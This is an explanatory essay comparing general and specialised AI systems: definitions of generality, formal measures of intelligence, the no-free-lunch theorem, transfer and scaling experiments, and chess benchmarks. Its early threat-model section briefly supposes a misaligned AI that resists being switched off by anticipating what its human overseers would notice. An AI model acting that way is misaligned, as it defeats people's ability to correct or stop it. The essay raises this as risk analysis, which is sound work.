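# General versus specialised AI: which performs better, and what the answer means for AI risk

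## What "narrow", "specialised" and "general" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess engine only plays chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write essays, translate, program, discuss tax law and also play chess. Developers can devote all of a system's resources to one job, while a system with many jobs may be able to use what it learned from one in another. Researchers disagree about which approach performs better, and the answer affects what kind of advanced AI companies are likely to build and which dangers are worth preparing for.

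If a chess engine beat every general AI system at chess, that alone would show almost nothing about whether a general AI could be dangerous, because hardly any account of dangerous AI involves chess. But the result could be the start of a longer argument. If specialists always beat generalists at particular tasks, companies may prefer to build specialists, which would reduce the danger if a dangerous system has to be general. Both conditions are open to challenge, and nobody can judge either without first settling what "specialised" and "general" mean.

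Whether an AI system is "dangerous" depends on the threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to cause harm. For example, a person who wants to make a nerve agent might ask an AI system for a recipe, and the abilities the system needs might all lie within chemistry. In misalignment, a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, and it might try to keep them from switching it off. This would require knowledge that it runs on a computer controlled by people and of what those people are likely to notice, as well as the ability to act on that knowledge in a sensible order. A chess engine could not make such a plan, because it represents only positions and moves.

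Many threat models, especially those about losing control of AI, therefore assume a general system. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces this assumption through several well-known texts. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so designs still better ones. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the subject, granted that calculators and chess programs already outdo people at their own tasks, but thought that further "profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace humans in all areas.

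### Three kinds of system, and three properties

A narrow system can do only one task or a few closely related ones. A specialised system, or specialist, is one its makers have optimised for one kind of task, whether or not it can do others. A general system, or generalist, performs tasks across many unrelated domains, or can learn to. Writers often treat "narrow" and "specialised" as synonyms, but a specialist that can also do many other kinds of task is not narrow.

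None of these words refers to how well a system performs. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its one task, and a general system could be mediocre at everything. The goal of the large AI companies is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People mostly use this term for AI that is about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, so it combines a range of tasks with a level of skill.

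Discussions of general AI also conflate breadth, generality and agency, which can occur separately. Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can already do. Generality is the ability to apply what it learned in some domains to new ones. Machine-learning researchers use the term "transfer" for the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. A system with much generality gets a lot of helpful transfer, including to tasks its makers never considered. Agency is the ability to plan and take actions towards a goal over many steps. A telephone full of apps has breadth but hardly any generality or agency.

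Four cases show how the terms apply.

| System | Narrow? | Specialised? | Breadth | Generality | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes | A few operations | None | None |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | One game | None outside chess | Only on the board |
| Language model fine-tuned for law | No | Yes | Wide | Some | Little, until someone gives it tools and a goal |
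| Human being | No | Partly, by evolution and by profession | Wide | High, over human tasks | Yes |

The calculator does not generalise, even when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The AI researcher François Chollet explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that generalising means coping with novelty and uncertainty, and a procedure that provably works for every input involves neither.

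In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter compared Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. They observed that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The people reprogramming it would be the ones showing generality. Chollet emphasises this distinction between a process that can produce new skills (here, the engineers' thinking) and the product of that process (here, the chess program).

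The distinction between narrow and specialised matters most for the legal model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which here might be statutes, contracts and judgments. The model could write code and explain chemistry before this training, and it still can afterwards unless the training damages those abilities. If a law firm gives its staff a product that accepts only legal questions, the firm has narrowed the model's use but not its abilities, and anyone who gets past the product's filter can use a general system.

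### Breadth or generality?

One way to separate breadth from generality is to compare the value of two hypothetical systems. System A is broader, with 1,000 specific skills but no transfer between them. System B has only 100 skills, but it is more general because it can apply each one in domains slightly different from those it learned the skill in.

It depends on whether B's extensions can serve as the base for further ones. If each skill opens up two neighbouring skills and the process stops there, B ends with 300, and A is still well ahead. If every new skill then opens up two more, B has 300 skills after the first round, 700 after the second and 1,500 after the third. The numbers are invented, and real skills do not multiply so neatly, but the difference between one step and a chain of steps is real. A tester who counts skills on a single day would rate A higher in either case.

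A sceptic can ask whether generality is anything more than a long list of skills. In the "subtraction test", we imagine having every specific capability that AGI is supposed to bring, each in its own narrow model, but without generality, and ask whether anything of value is missing. The obvious answer is adaptability, but the sceptic will reply that adaptability is another capability that belongs on the list.

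That reply is weaker than it first appears, because a list of narrow models can cover only tasks that somebody has thought of. If the list includes "learn whatever turns up", the model for that task is not narrow, and the subtraction has not taken place. Chollet's rule is that measuring a system by its performance at a task is right only when the task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. That may well be true for protein structures or chess, but a household robot or a personal assistant meets situations that its makers did not foresee.

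One can apply the same test to a threat model by listing the abilities the harm requires and asking whether separate narrow systems could supply them all. Narrow systems might supply everything needed for a chemical recipe, but the abilities a system needs to improvise against people trying to stop it are hard to list in advance.

### Two ways to define intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks among the closest to a consensus in the field. In their formal version an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. Anything that a computer program could generate counts as an environment, provided that the total reward it can hand out never exceeds 1. The universal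 intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so that each additional bit halves the weight of an environment. Simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

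The formula gives a very low score to an engine that only plays chess, such as Deep Blue. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Flawless play can then add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, which is less than one part in 10^300, and Deep Blue scores little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the learner repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game to Deep Blue, but its universal intelligence is higher because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere.

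No program can compute K exactly, so any real test has to approximate it. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language shifts K by at most a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But the simplest environments get most of the weight, and among those even a modest shift could change which of two agents scores higher.

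Chollet starts from a different complaint. High skill at a task says little about intelligence, he argues, because developers can buy skill in two ways: by building in knowledge of the task, or by supplying unlimited training data. His example is a program that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good response, and meets a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough data it could master any video game while having next to no ability to generalise. Intelligence, for Chollet, is efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula has roughly this form:

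intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system had built in at the start, and experience is what it has seen since. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the test situations are less like the training. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 500 games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this standard, although they play equally well.

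Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that tells new cats from new dogs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly, across one wide area of activity. The most general systems handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and perhaps other animals. He judged the deep-learning systems of the day to be local generalisers, but that was before language models took on such a variety of work, and his judgement does not settle how to classify them. He also warned that a battery of tests measures mainly breadth if the developers knew the tests beforehand, and this warning still applies.

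### Are human beings general?

Chollet calls human cognition general "in a limited sense". In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, disagreed publicly over whether it is general at all. LeCun told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence"; The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and Hassabis's reply. LeCun said that people's sense of being general is an illusion. He cited chess, which he said humans play badly because their memory is too small to search the tree of possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he added that a general intelligence would not lose to a $30 chess gadget.

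Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. As for chess, he found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all.

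In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three co-authors reply that humans are not general even in Hassabis's sense. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and do not notice the rest because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

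A small example shows how minute the fraction is. Ten dots, each black or white, can form 2^10, or 1,024, patterns. A rule for answering a yes-or-no question about the dots assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. An eye takes in vastly more than ten dots, so the number of possible rules about what it sees is far larger.

The counting is correct, but it proves less than LeCun's side needs. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern, so the only way to apply one is to look up each answer in a table. Nobody has a use for such rules, so a mind loses nothing by being unable to learn them. Hassabis's appeal to computability is weak because it sets the bar too low. A blank laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, yet it knows and learns nothing until someone supplies one. Knowing what a system could do with unlimited resources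 doesn't tell us what it can learn in a lifetime or a training run.

Chollet's comparison with physical fitness seems closer to the truth than either. Human bodies evolved for something like running on the savanna, but people also climb Everest and swim the Channel. They are still helpless in most of the universe, from the deep sea to the surface of Venus. Whether the human body counts as general therefore depends on the range of places considered, and Chollet holds that a system is likewise more or less intelligent only relative to some range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it looks more like the ordinary use of "general". A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness, but only in people.

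Much of the disagreement is therefore about vocabulary, as LeCun partly concedes. He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually match humans in all domains. So the claim that humans are specialised gives no reason to expect AI to stay narrow. LeCun is less worried than others for a separate reason, which he gave on the podcast: "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." A threat model is concerned with the world people live in, including its software, laboratories, money and persuasion. A system that could learn to operate across all of these would be general enough, however well or badly it handled arbitrary rules about dots.

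The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that Hassabis regards high scores on fixed benchmarks as tuning for narrow tasks. AGI in his sense would need the whole range of human cognition, as well as original thought. He has proposed a test of generality that a system could not pass through breadth alone. Given only the science known before 1901, the system would have to arrive unaided at what Einstein published in 1905.

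### Against ranking minds on one line

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to want one. They reject the picture of AI progress as movement up a scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. To place a system on that scale, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the scores. Two equally reasonable ways of doing this might give the same system very different scores. Human performance is also a poor yardstick, because it is an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses. People learn languages easily but are bad at abstract logic and mental arithmetic.

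Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the term "strange intelligence" for AI's mix of abilities, which are superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within one area, AI sometimes combines real insight with errors that few people would make. An image classifier may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, but they argue that this does not show it is unintelligent across the board, just as optical illusions do not show this about people. Nor does a high score on an IQ test guarantee that a machine has wider abilities, although in humans the two go together at least to some extent.

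The case against a single scale is persuasive, but it still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another on every task anyone cares about, and better on some, it is more capable under any sensible weighting of those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. This forecast does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions, since a machine could in principle overtake people on every dimension they care about.

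A threat model depends on whether a system has particular abilities, not on how it ranks overall. A strange intelligence may have those abilities while lacking others that seem much easier. For example, a language model that miscounts the letters in a word might still write a working computer virus.

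## Why specialising might beat generality, and why it might not

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, argue that specialised AI will usually beat general AI at particular tasks. They give four main reasons. A mathematical result called "no free lunch" shows that no method works best on every problem. Resources are finite, so a system that covers more tasks has fewer resources for each. Training on one task can worsen performance on another. Competition, in both nature and markets, favours whoever fits a niche best.

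All four arguments are partly right, but none shows that a general system must do worse than a specialist at the specialist's own task. The general system tends to do worse when its capacity (how much it can store and compute, which depends mainly on its size) is small, when its tasks have little in common, and when the specialist would have plenty of data.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied searches in which the only way to find out how good an option is is to try it. There is a finite set of points, and a problem f gives each point one of a finite set of values. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next point in the light of the points and values so far, without ever going back to an old one. After m looks it has produced an ordered list of values, d. The theorem is that for any two algorithms A₁ and A₂,

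Σ_f P(d | f, m, A₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, A₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and P is the probability that the algorithm's first m looks produce exactly the list d. Over all problems taken together, then, each list of values turns up equally often whichever algorithm does the searching. It follows that any measure of performance that depends only on those values, such as the best value found so far, has the same average for all algorithms. The theorem does not cover running time.

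To see why, suppose three points, a, b and c, are each worth 0 or 1, which makes 2^3 = 8 possible problems. A search looks for a 1 and stops when it finds one or has checked all three points.

| Values of a, b, c | Looks in the order a, b, c | Looks in the order c, b, a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
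| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Over all eight problems the two orders do equally well. If the searcher knows that a is worth 1, only the top four rows remain. Starting at a then takes 1 look and starting at c takes 1.75 on average, so knowing a's value saves three quarters of a look. In the bottom four rows, where a is worth 0, starting at a takes 2.5 looks on average and starting at c takes 1.75, so starting at a adds the same three quarters of a look that it saved in the top four.

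An algorithm that chose its next point based on the values it had already found would do no better over all eight problems. Whatever the value of a, b is worth 1 in exactly half of the remaining problems, so the values already found carry no information about the others. Wolpert and Macready point out that an algorithm that always climbs is therefore no better at finding a summit, averaged over all problems, than one that always descends.

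Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI good at literally everything computable is not feasible. That is fair, but the theorem applies to specialists and generalists alike. An algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, and for a general algorithm those others could be problems that nobody will ever have. In the example, the four problems that favour starting at a could represent one profession's work or all the work in the world. Wolpert and Macready explain that the equal averages hold when every problem is equally likely. Otherwise, performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems that occur. This is how they reconcile the theorem with the practical success of general-purpose search methods.

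The no free lunch theorem is also about learning methods, whereas the dispute is about finished systems. A company could use the same method to train a hundred specialists, one for each task, or one generalist for all hundred tasks, and the theorem gives it no reason to prefer either.

### Shared structure

In the machine learning version of the theorem, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that this average is irrelevant in practice, because real problems look nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the quantity K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Random data can almost never be compressed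 much, since at most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data usually compress well because they contain regularities, which a learner needs in order to predict anything.

Goldblum and colleagues prove that if the labels in a large dataset are random, no classifier of limited size is likely to do noticeably better than guessing. They then use trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets to far shorter lengths than random labels would allow.

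This alone would not help a generalist, since each field might have its own kind of regularity and need its own kind of learner. So Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned to predict the labels, even though the tables had no spatial structure for them to exploit. A mathematical limit on their errors, calculated from how far the networks could be compressed, accounted for most of their performance. Goldblum and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, as do untrained language models with random weights. Their explanation is that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, which are common in most fields.

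A general learner can do better than chance in many fields without being the best in any of them. A network designed for photographs may predict airline delays quite well and still do worse than a method designed for tables. A preference for simplicity helps specialised systems too. Goldblum and colleagues rebut the supposed proof that a general learner must fail, but their work doesn't settle which system will do better at a given task.

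### Finite resources

One argument for specialising is that resources are limited. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each falls towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. But real systems only need to handle a finite number of tasks, so the disadvantage of generality depends on how many more resources each extra task requires, which may be very little. For example, a student who has learned statistics for biology does not have to learn it again for economics.

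Goldfeder and colleagues also point to planning, where the computation needed quickly becomes unmanageable in the worst case. An agent can avoid this if it only faces certain environments whose structure it can exploit. But a general agent can exploit structure too, once it has recognised which kind of problem it faces. It can use one method to plan a warehouse route and another to plan a dinner party, and does not need a single method that works for every conceivable plan.

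It is possible to state exactly when a further task costs something, at least for an idealised language model. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, assumes that the world is in one of a finite number of states, and that the state affects which words are likely to come next. A model keeps some of these states apart and merges others, treating them as the same. The lowest prediction error it can achieve is then

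error = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging

Some uncertainty about the next word is unavoidable, because it remains even when the true state is known. Merging states adds no further uncertainty exactly when the model merges only states that make no difference to the next word in any training context.

Dalla Riva's "generalist advantage" theorem follows from this. Let Δ_t be how much merging states worsens performance on task t, and Δ_D the same quantity for an equal mixture of all the tasks. If a generalist has Δ_D = 0, then Δ_t = 0 for every t, because the model must keep apart every pair of states that any task requires it to distinguish. It therefore matches every specialist on the specialist's own task, since no model can get below the unavoidable uncertainty. A specialist that merges two states that another task requires it to distinguish will do worse than the generalist on that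 task.

The assumption that the model has enough capacity to do every task perfectly can fail. Suppose that the weather is warm or cold and wet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. One task depends only on the temperature and another only on the rain. A specialist in either task has to store one distinction, or one bit, and a generalist has to store two. If a model has room for only one bit, each specialist can be perfect at its task, but the generalist must fall short on at least one. Dalla Riva proves that every set of tasks has such a capacity threshold, equal to the information in all the distinctions that the tasks require. Enlarging the model does not lower the threshold. Adding tasks can raise it, but does not always do so. If the second task also depended only on the temperature, a generalist would need no more room than a specialist.

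The theorem shows that, in principle, breadth is a handicap only when a model's capacity is limited. But it describes the best a model could do with the distinctions it keeps, and actual training may fall well short of that. It therefore does not predict that any real generalist will match the specialists.

### Positive and negative transfer

During training, each example shifts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) to reduce the error on that example. If two tasks require similar shifts, training on one improves performance on the other, which is called positive transfer. If they require opposite shifts in the same weights, training produces a compromise that isn't ideal for either task, which is called negative transfer. Training on one task can also worsen performance on another because both use the model's limited capacity.

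Goldfeder and colleagues expect negative transfer to keep a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry from matching a specialist such as AlphaFold on proteins. They make an exception for a system that recovers specialisation internally, for instance by routing each input to a dedicated part. This exception is so large that it is hard to see what result would count against them, because if a general system beat every specialist, they could say that it must have specialists inside it. A system with a protein part and a laundry part is still a general system to a user or in a threat model.

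Languages make a good test of transfer, because researchers can add them to a model one by one and measure the effect. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, drawing on text in more than 400 languages. They compared a model trained on one language with a model of the same size that received half its text in that language and half in another. If the other language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs exactly twice as much text in total to become equally good at the target language. The transfer score is

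score = (2d − d₂) / d

where d is the amount of text that the single-language model received, here 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and d₂ is the amount the bilingual model needed to catch up.

In most pairs, the languages interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that do not, which by the formula means 2.23 and 2.39 times as much text instead of twice as much. Closely related languages did better, and Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese clearly helped one another. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict the effect in the other direction. Longpre and colleagues measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the others from how a multilingual model changed when they trained it further on one language, so individual scores are less certain than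 the overall pattern. Interference shrank as models grew, which suggests that much of it came from languages competing for limited model capacity.

### What an extra language costs

The same experiments give a price for breadth. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula to the error L of models trained on equal amounts of text in each language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text per language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The middle term is the error from the model being too small, and the last term is the error from having too little text. With one language, K drops out and the formula becomes a standard scaling law, which relates a model's error to its size and data.

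Longpre and colleagues found exponents on K, the number of languages, of φ = 0.11 for the size term and ψ = −0.04 for the data term. Doubling the number of languages therefore makes the size term about 8% larger (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08), because more languages share the same parameters, and the data term about 3% smaller (2^−0.04 ≈ 0.97), because each language benefits a little from the text of the others. This probably explains how most pairs can score badly even though the formula includes some positive transfer. Both models in each comparison were the same size, so the score also reflected the parameters needed for the second language.

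To handle four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. Text per language falls by 32%. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by total text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

The specialist alternative is to train four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages. If the four groups are similar, this takes 4 times the original compute and 4 times the original number of parameters. One broad model therefore takes slightly less compute to train and about a third of the storage. It takes more compute to run, because each word of output uses all of its parameters, and it has 1.4 times as many as a single specialist. A company with many users might care more about that than about training compute.

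Languages are a favourable case for a general model, since people use all of them to talk about much the same world. Protein structures and laundry presumably have less in common, so the exponent φ could be higher for them. The formula also concerns average error in predicting text, which may not track every skill that depends on language. But it does show that a modest increase in model size can be enough to offset the disadvantage of breadth.

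### Scarce data

A specialist with few examples of its own task may do better if it also uses data from other tasks, even imperfectly related ones. Suppose a delivery company wants to estimate the average delivery time in one town. Individual deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the town's true average differs from the national one by 2 minutes. An estimate from n local deliveries has an expected squared error of 10²/n, or 100/n. The national average, which the company knows almost exactly, has a squared error of 2² = 4. With 10 local records, the local estimate has an expected squared error of 10, so the national average is more accurate. With 100 records, that error falls to 1 and the local estimate is more accurate. At 25 records the two are equally accurate, and their midpoint is better than either, with an expected squared error of 2.

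The machine learning equivalent of that midpoint is to train a model broadly, then train it further on the one task. Longpre and colleagues took models trained on about 420 languages, trained them further on a single language, and compared them with new models trained only on that language. Among models with 2 billion parameters, those that started multilingual did better up to a point between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Beyond that, the models trained from scratch did better. Longpre and colleagues leave explaining the reversal to future work.

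Few languages have that much text. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. To reach 144 billion tokens of Swahili, a developer would have to train on all the Swahili text about 187 times, and each repetition adds less than the one before.

The crossing point also depends on model size. The estimated compute at which training from scratch overtakes starting from a multilingual model grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.65. Doubling the model's size therefore raises the compute needed about 3.1 times and the text about 1.6 times, so larger models benefit from the multilingual start for longer. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable only if the developer can download that model instead of training it. The crossing point would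 also shift if the multilingual model were trained on a different mix of languages.

The scarce-data argument supports broad training, but a broadly trained model can still become a specialised product. For example, a developer can take a multilingual model and train it further on Swahili alone. English, which has abundant data, gained least from sharing a model, so developers who care only about a data-rich task have the best reason to specialise from the beginning.

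### Generality, accuracy and simplicity

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, describe the trade-off as a frontier that developers can push outwards. They build on an older idea about scientific models. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins described a conflict between generality, realism and precision, and ten years later the psychologist Warren Thorngate argued that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at once. Hasan and colleagues propose the formula

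S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

in which S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and the positive numbers α and β determine the shape of the curve. For a fixed level of simplicity, more generality means less accuracy. Lower simplicity moves the whole curve outwards, so a more complex system can have more of both.

With α = 2 and β = 1, chosen only for illustration, the formula becomes S = 1 − A² − G². At a simplicity of 0.5, a specialist with a generality of 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.7, and a generalist with a generality of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.5. If the generalist's makers reduce its simplicity to 0.2, its accuracy rises to about 0.74, and it beats the simpler specialist at the specialist's own work. An equally complex specialist would reach 0.89.

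Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on financial text, which did better at finance than the more general GPT-3 but then fell behind the much more complex GPT-4. GPT-4's users see only a text box and hardly notice the complexity, but its developers and the companies that adopt it have to manage it. Those companies need staff, data pipelines and controls to make the system reliable.

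The formula assumes the trade-off instead of explaining it. At any fixed level of simplicity, more generality always means less accuracy, which rules out positive transfer. Yet adding Spanish can make a small model with little data more accurate at Portuguese without making it larger. The frontier is more useful as a warning about comparing systems of different sizes. When a large generalist beats a small specialist, this does not show that generality helps, because an equally large specialist might have won. But that specialist may not exist, since someone would have to spend as much on finance alone as another company spends on a system for everything, and a bank can only choose among products that have been built.

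### Specialists in nature and in markets

Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who observe that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Improving in one niche often means getting worse in another, so natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. They see the same process in markets, where firms that perform too poorly disappear, and they expect the same of AI systems that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate.

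A bird has only one beak, which cannot be both thick enough to crack seeds and thin enough to reach nectar. Software is less constrained, because developers can enlarge a model until it has room for different jobs. In the multilingual experiments, models needed far less than double the size to handle four times as many languages. Nature also has many successful generalists, such as rats and crows, which do well where conditions vary.

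Dalla Riva draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. The paper builds on earlier perception research, which suggests that selection for a single task tends to favour senses that discard much of what is true about the world, while selection for many tasks favours senses that preserve it. If companies keep and copy the models that do well across many tests, they could likewise be selecting for models that keep more distinctions. Dalla Riva attaches several conditions, including that the demands on models stay fairly stable, and considers them more plausible in controlled experiments than in the commercial market.

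The analogy with evolution can support either side, depending on whether the environment favours specialists or generalists. Markets can also favour either. A customer who needs twenty different tasks done might prefer one system that is good at all of them to twenty that are each slightly better at one.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that specialised systems could be especially valuable where human judgement is systematically poor, as in statistics with very many variables. That is a good reason to want superhuman skill at such work, but a general system could have that skill too.

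### The bitter lesson

The central observation of AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, as Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it, is that methods which scale with computing power tend to outperform methods based on knowledge of a particular domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but deny that it counts against specialisation, and they are right that it concerns a different question from whether general systems outperform specialised ones.

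A programmer who writes what chess masters know into an engine is building in domain knowledge. Another programmer might give an engine only the rules and let it learn by playing millions of games against itself. The second engine follows Sutton's lesson, but it is just as narrow as the first. A system could also be broad without following the lesson, for example if thousands of experts wrote its rules by hand for hundreds of subjects and it used no learning from large-scale computation.

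Goldfeder and colleagues expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins as computing power grows, but that a system will still benefit from specialising in them. Only the first claim comes from Sutton. Whether specialising helps depends on how much protein data there is, how large the model is, and whether learning about other things would help it with proteins.

The lesson may favour generalists indirectly. When each field needed its own hand-built methods, combining fields in one system was laborious. Goldblum and colleagues describe how separate techniques for text and for images gave way to neural networks, and how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can now do the work of all of them. A common method makes it much easier to train one system on data from every field, although a laboratory can just as well train a transformer on proteins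 alone.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI is also less specialised than their arguments suggest. They call it "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect it to require a variety of models and parts, but a system that can learn tasks across so many unrelated domains is general by the definition used here, even if it concentrates on one task at a time. Someone assessing its dangers would have to consider the skills it could quickly acquire as well as those it already had.

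## When specialists outperform generalists: the measurements

These arguments don't settle which kind of system does better at a given task, and tests so far have had mixed results. Chess engines still play far better than general models, and specialised systems have also won comparisons in finance and robotics. General models have overtaken specialised systems in programming contests and mathematics, and did better in a disputed study of medical questions.

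### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison tests both systems on the same task at the same date, and reports what each costs to run and which tools it may use. The date matters because general models improve every few months. In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) write that specialised models have often seemed to match the leading general models but had really matched the previous generation. Tool access alone can decide the result, since a general model that is allowed to run a chess engine can play as well as the engine.

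Models often answer better when they can spend longer on a question, so a score means little unless the tester states how long the model had. A buyer may also prefer a slightly worse system that is ten times cheaper. It also helps to know who ran the test and what they had to gain, because a company can choose a task that suits its product without cheating.

Most published comparisons, even fair ones, show only which of two products performs better today. That is enough for a hospital choosing between them, but people often cite the results as evidence about whether specialising itself helps. Testing that requires two systems of the same size and generation that differ only in what they trained on.

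### Chess and proteins

Chess ratings predict results. A player rated d points below an opponent should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A player 200 points weaker should score about 0.24.

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public ranking, estimates the strength of language models from their games, using engines with fixed ratings as reference points. In late 2026 the best language model on it was a version of Google's Gemini 4 called Carbon, with a rating of 2243. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867. These numbers are rough. Gemini's comes from 13 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2038 to 2449. The site estimates that 2243 corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, which would make Gemini a strong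 club player.

Chess engines have their own rating lists. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against one another, gave Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792 at fast chess in May. The two lists use different opponents and time limits, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, and CCRL advises readers to consult several lists. But even if CCRL's ratings were 700 points too high relative to the other list, a gap of about 850 points would remain, and Gemini would score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

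Stockfish is also much cheaper, since it runs on an ordinary computer while Gemini's games cost about 35 cents each. An August 2026 essay published by O'Reilly argues that this is to be expected, because nearly all of a language model's parameters and training are useless for chess. The essay also describes earlier chatbots that broke the rules on almost every move, but the best models now rarely do. In the late 2026 ranking, 99.8% of Gemini's moves were legal at the first attempt.

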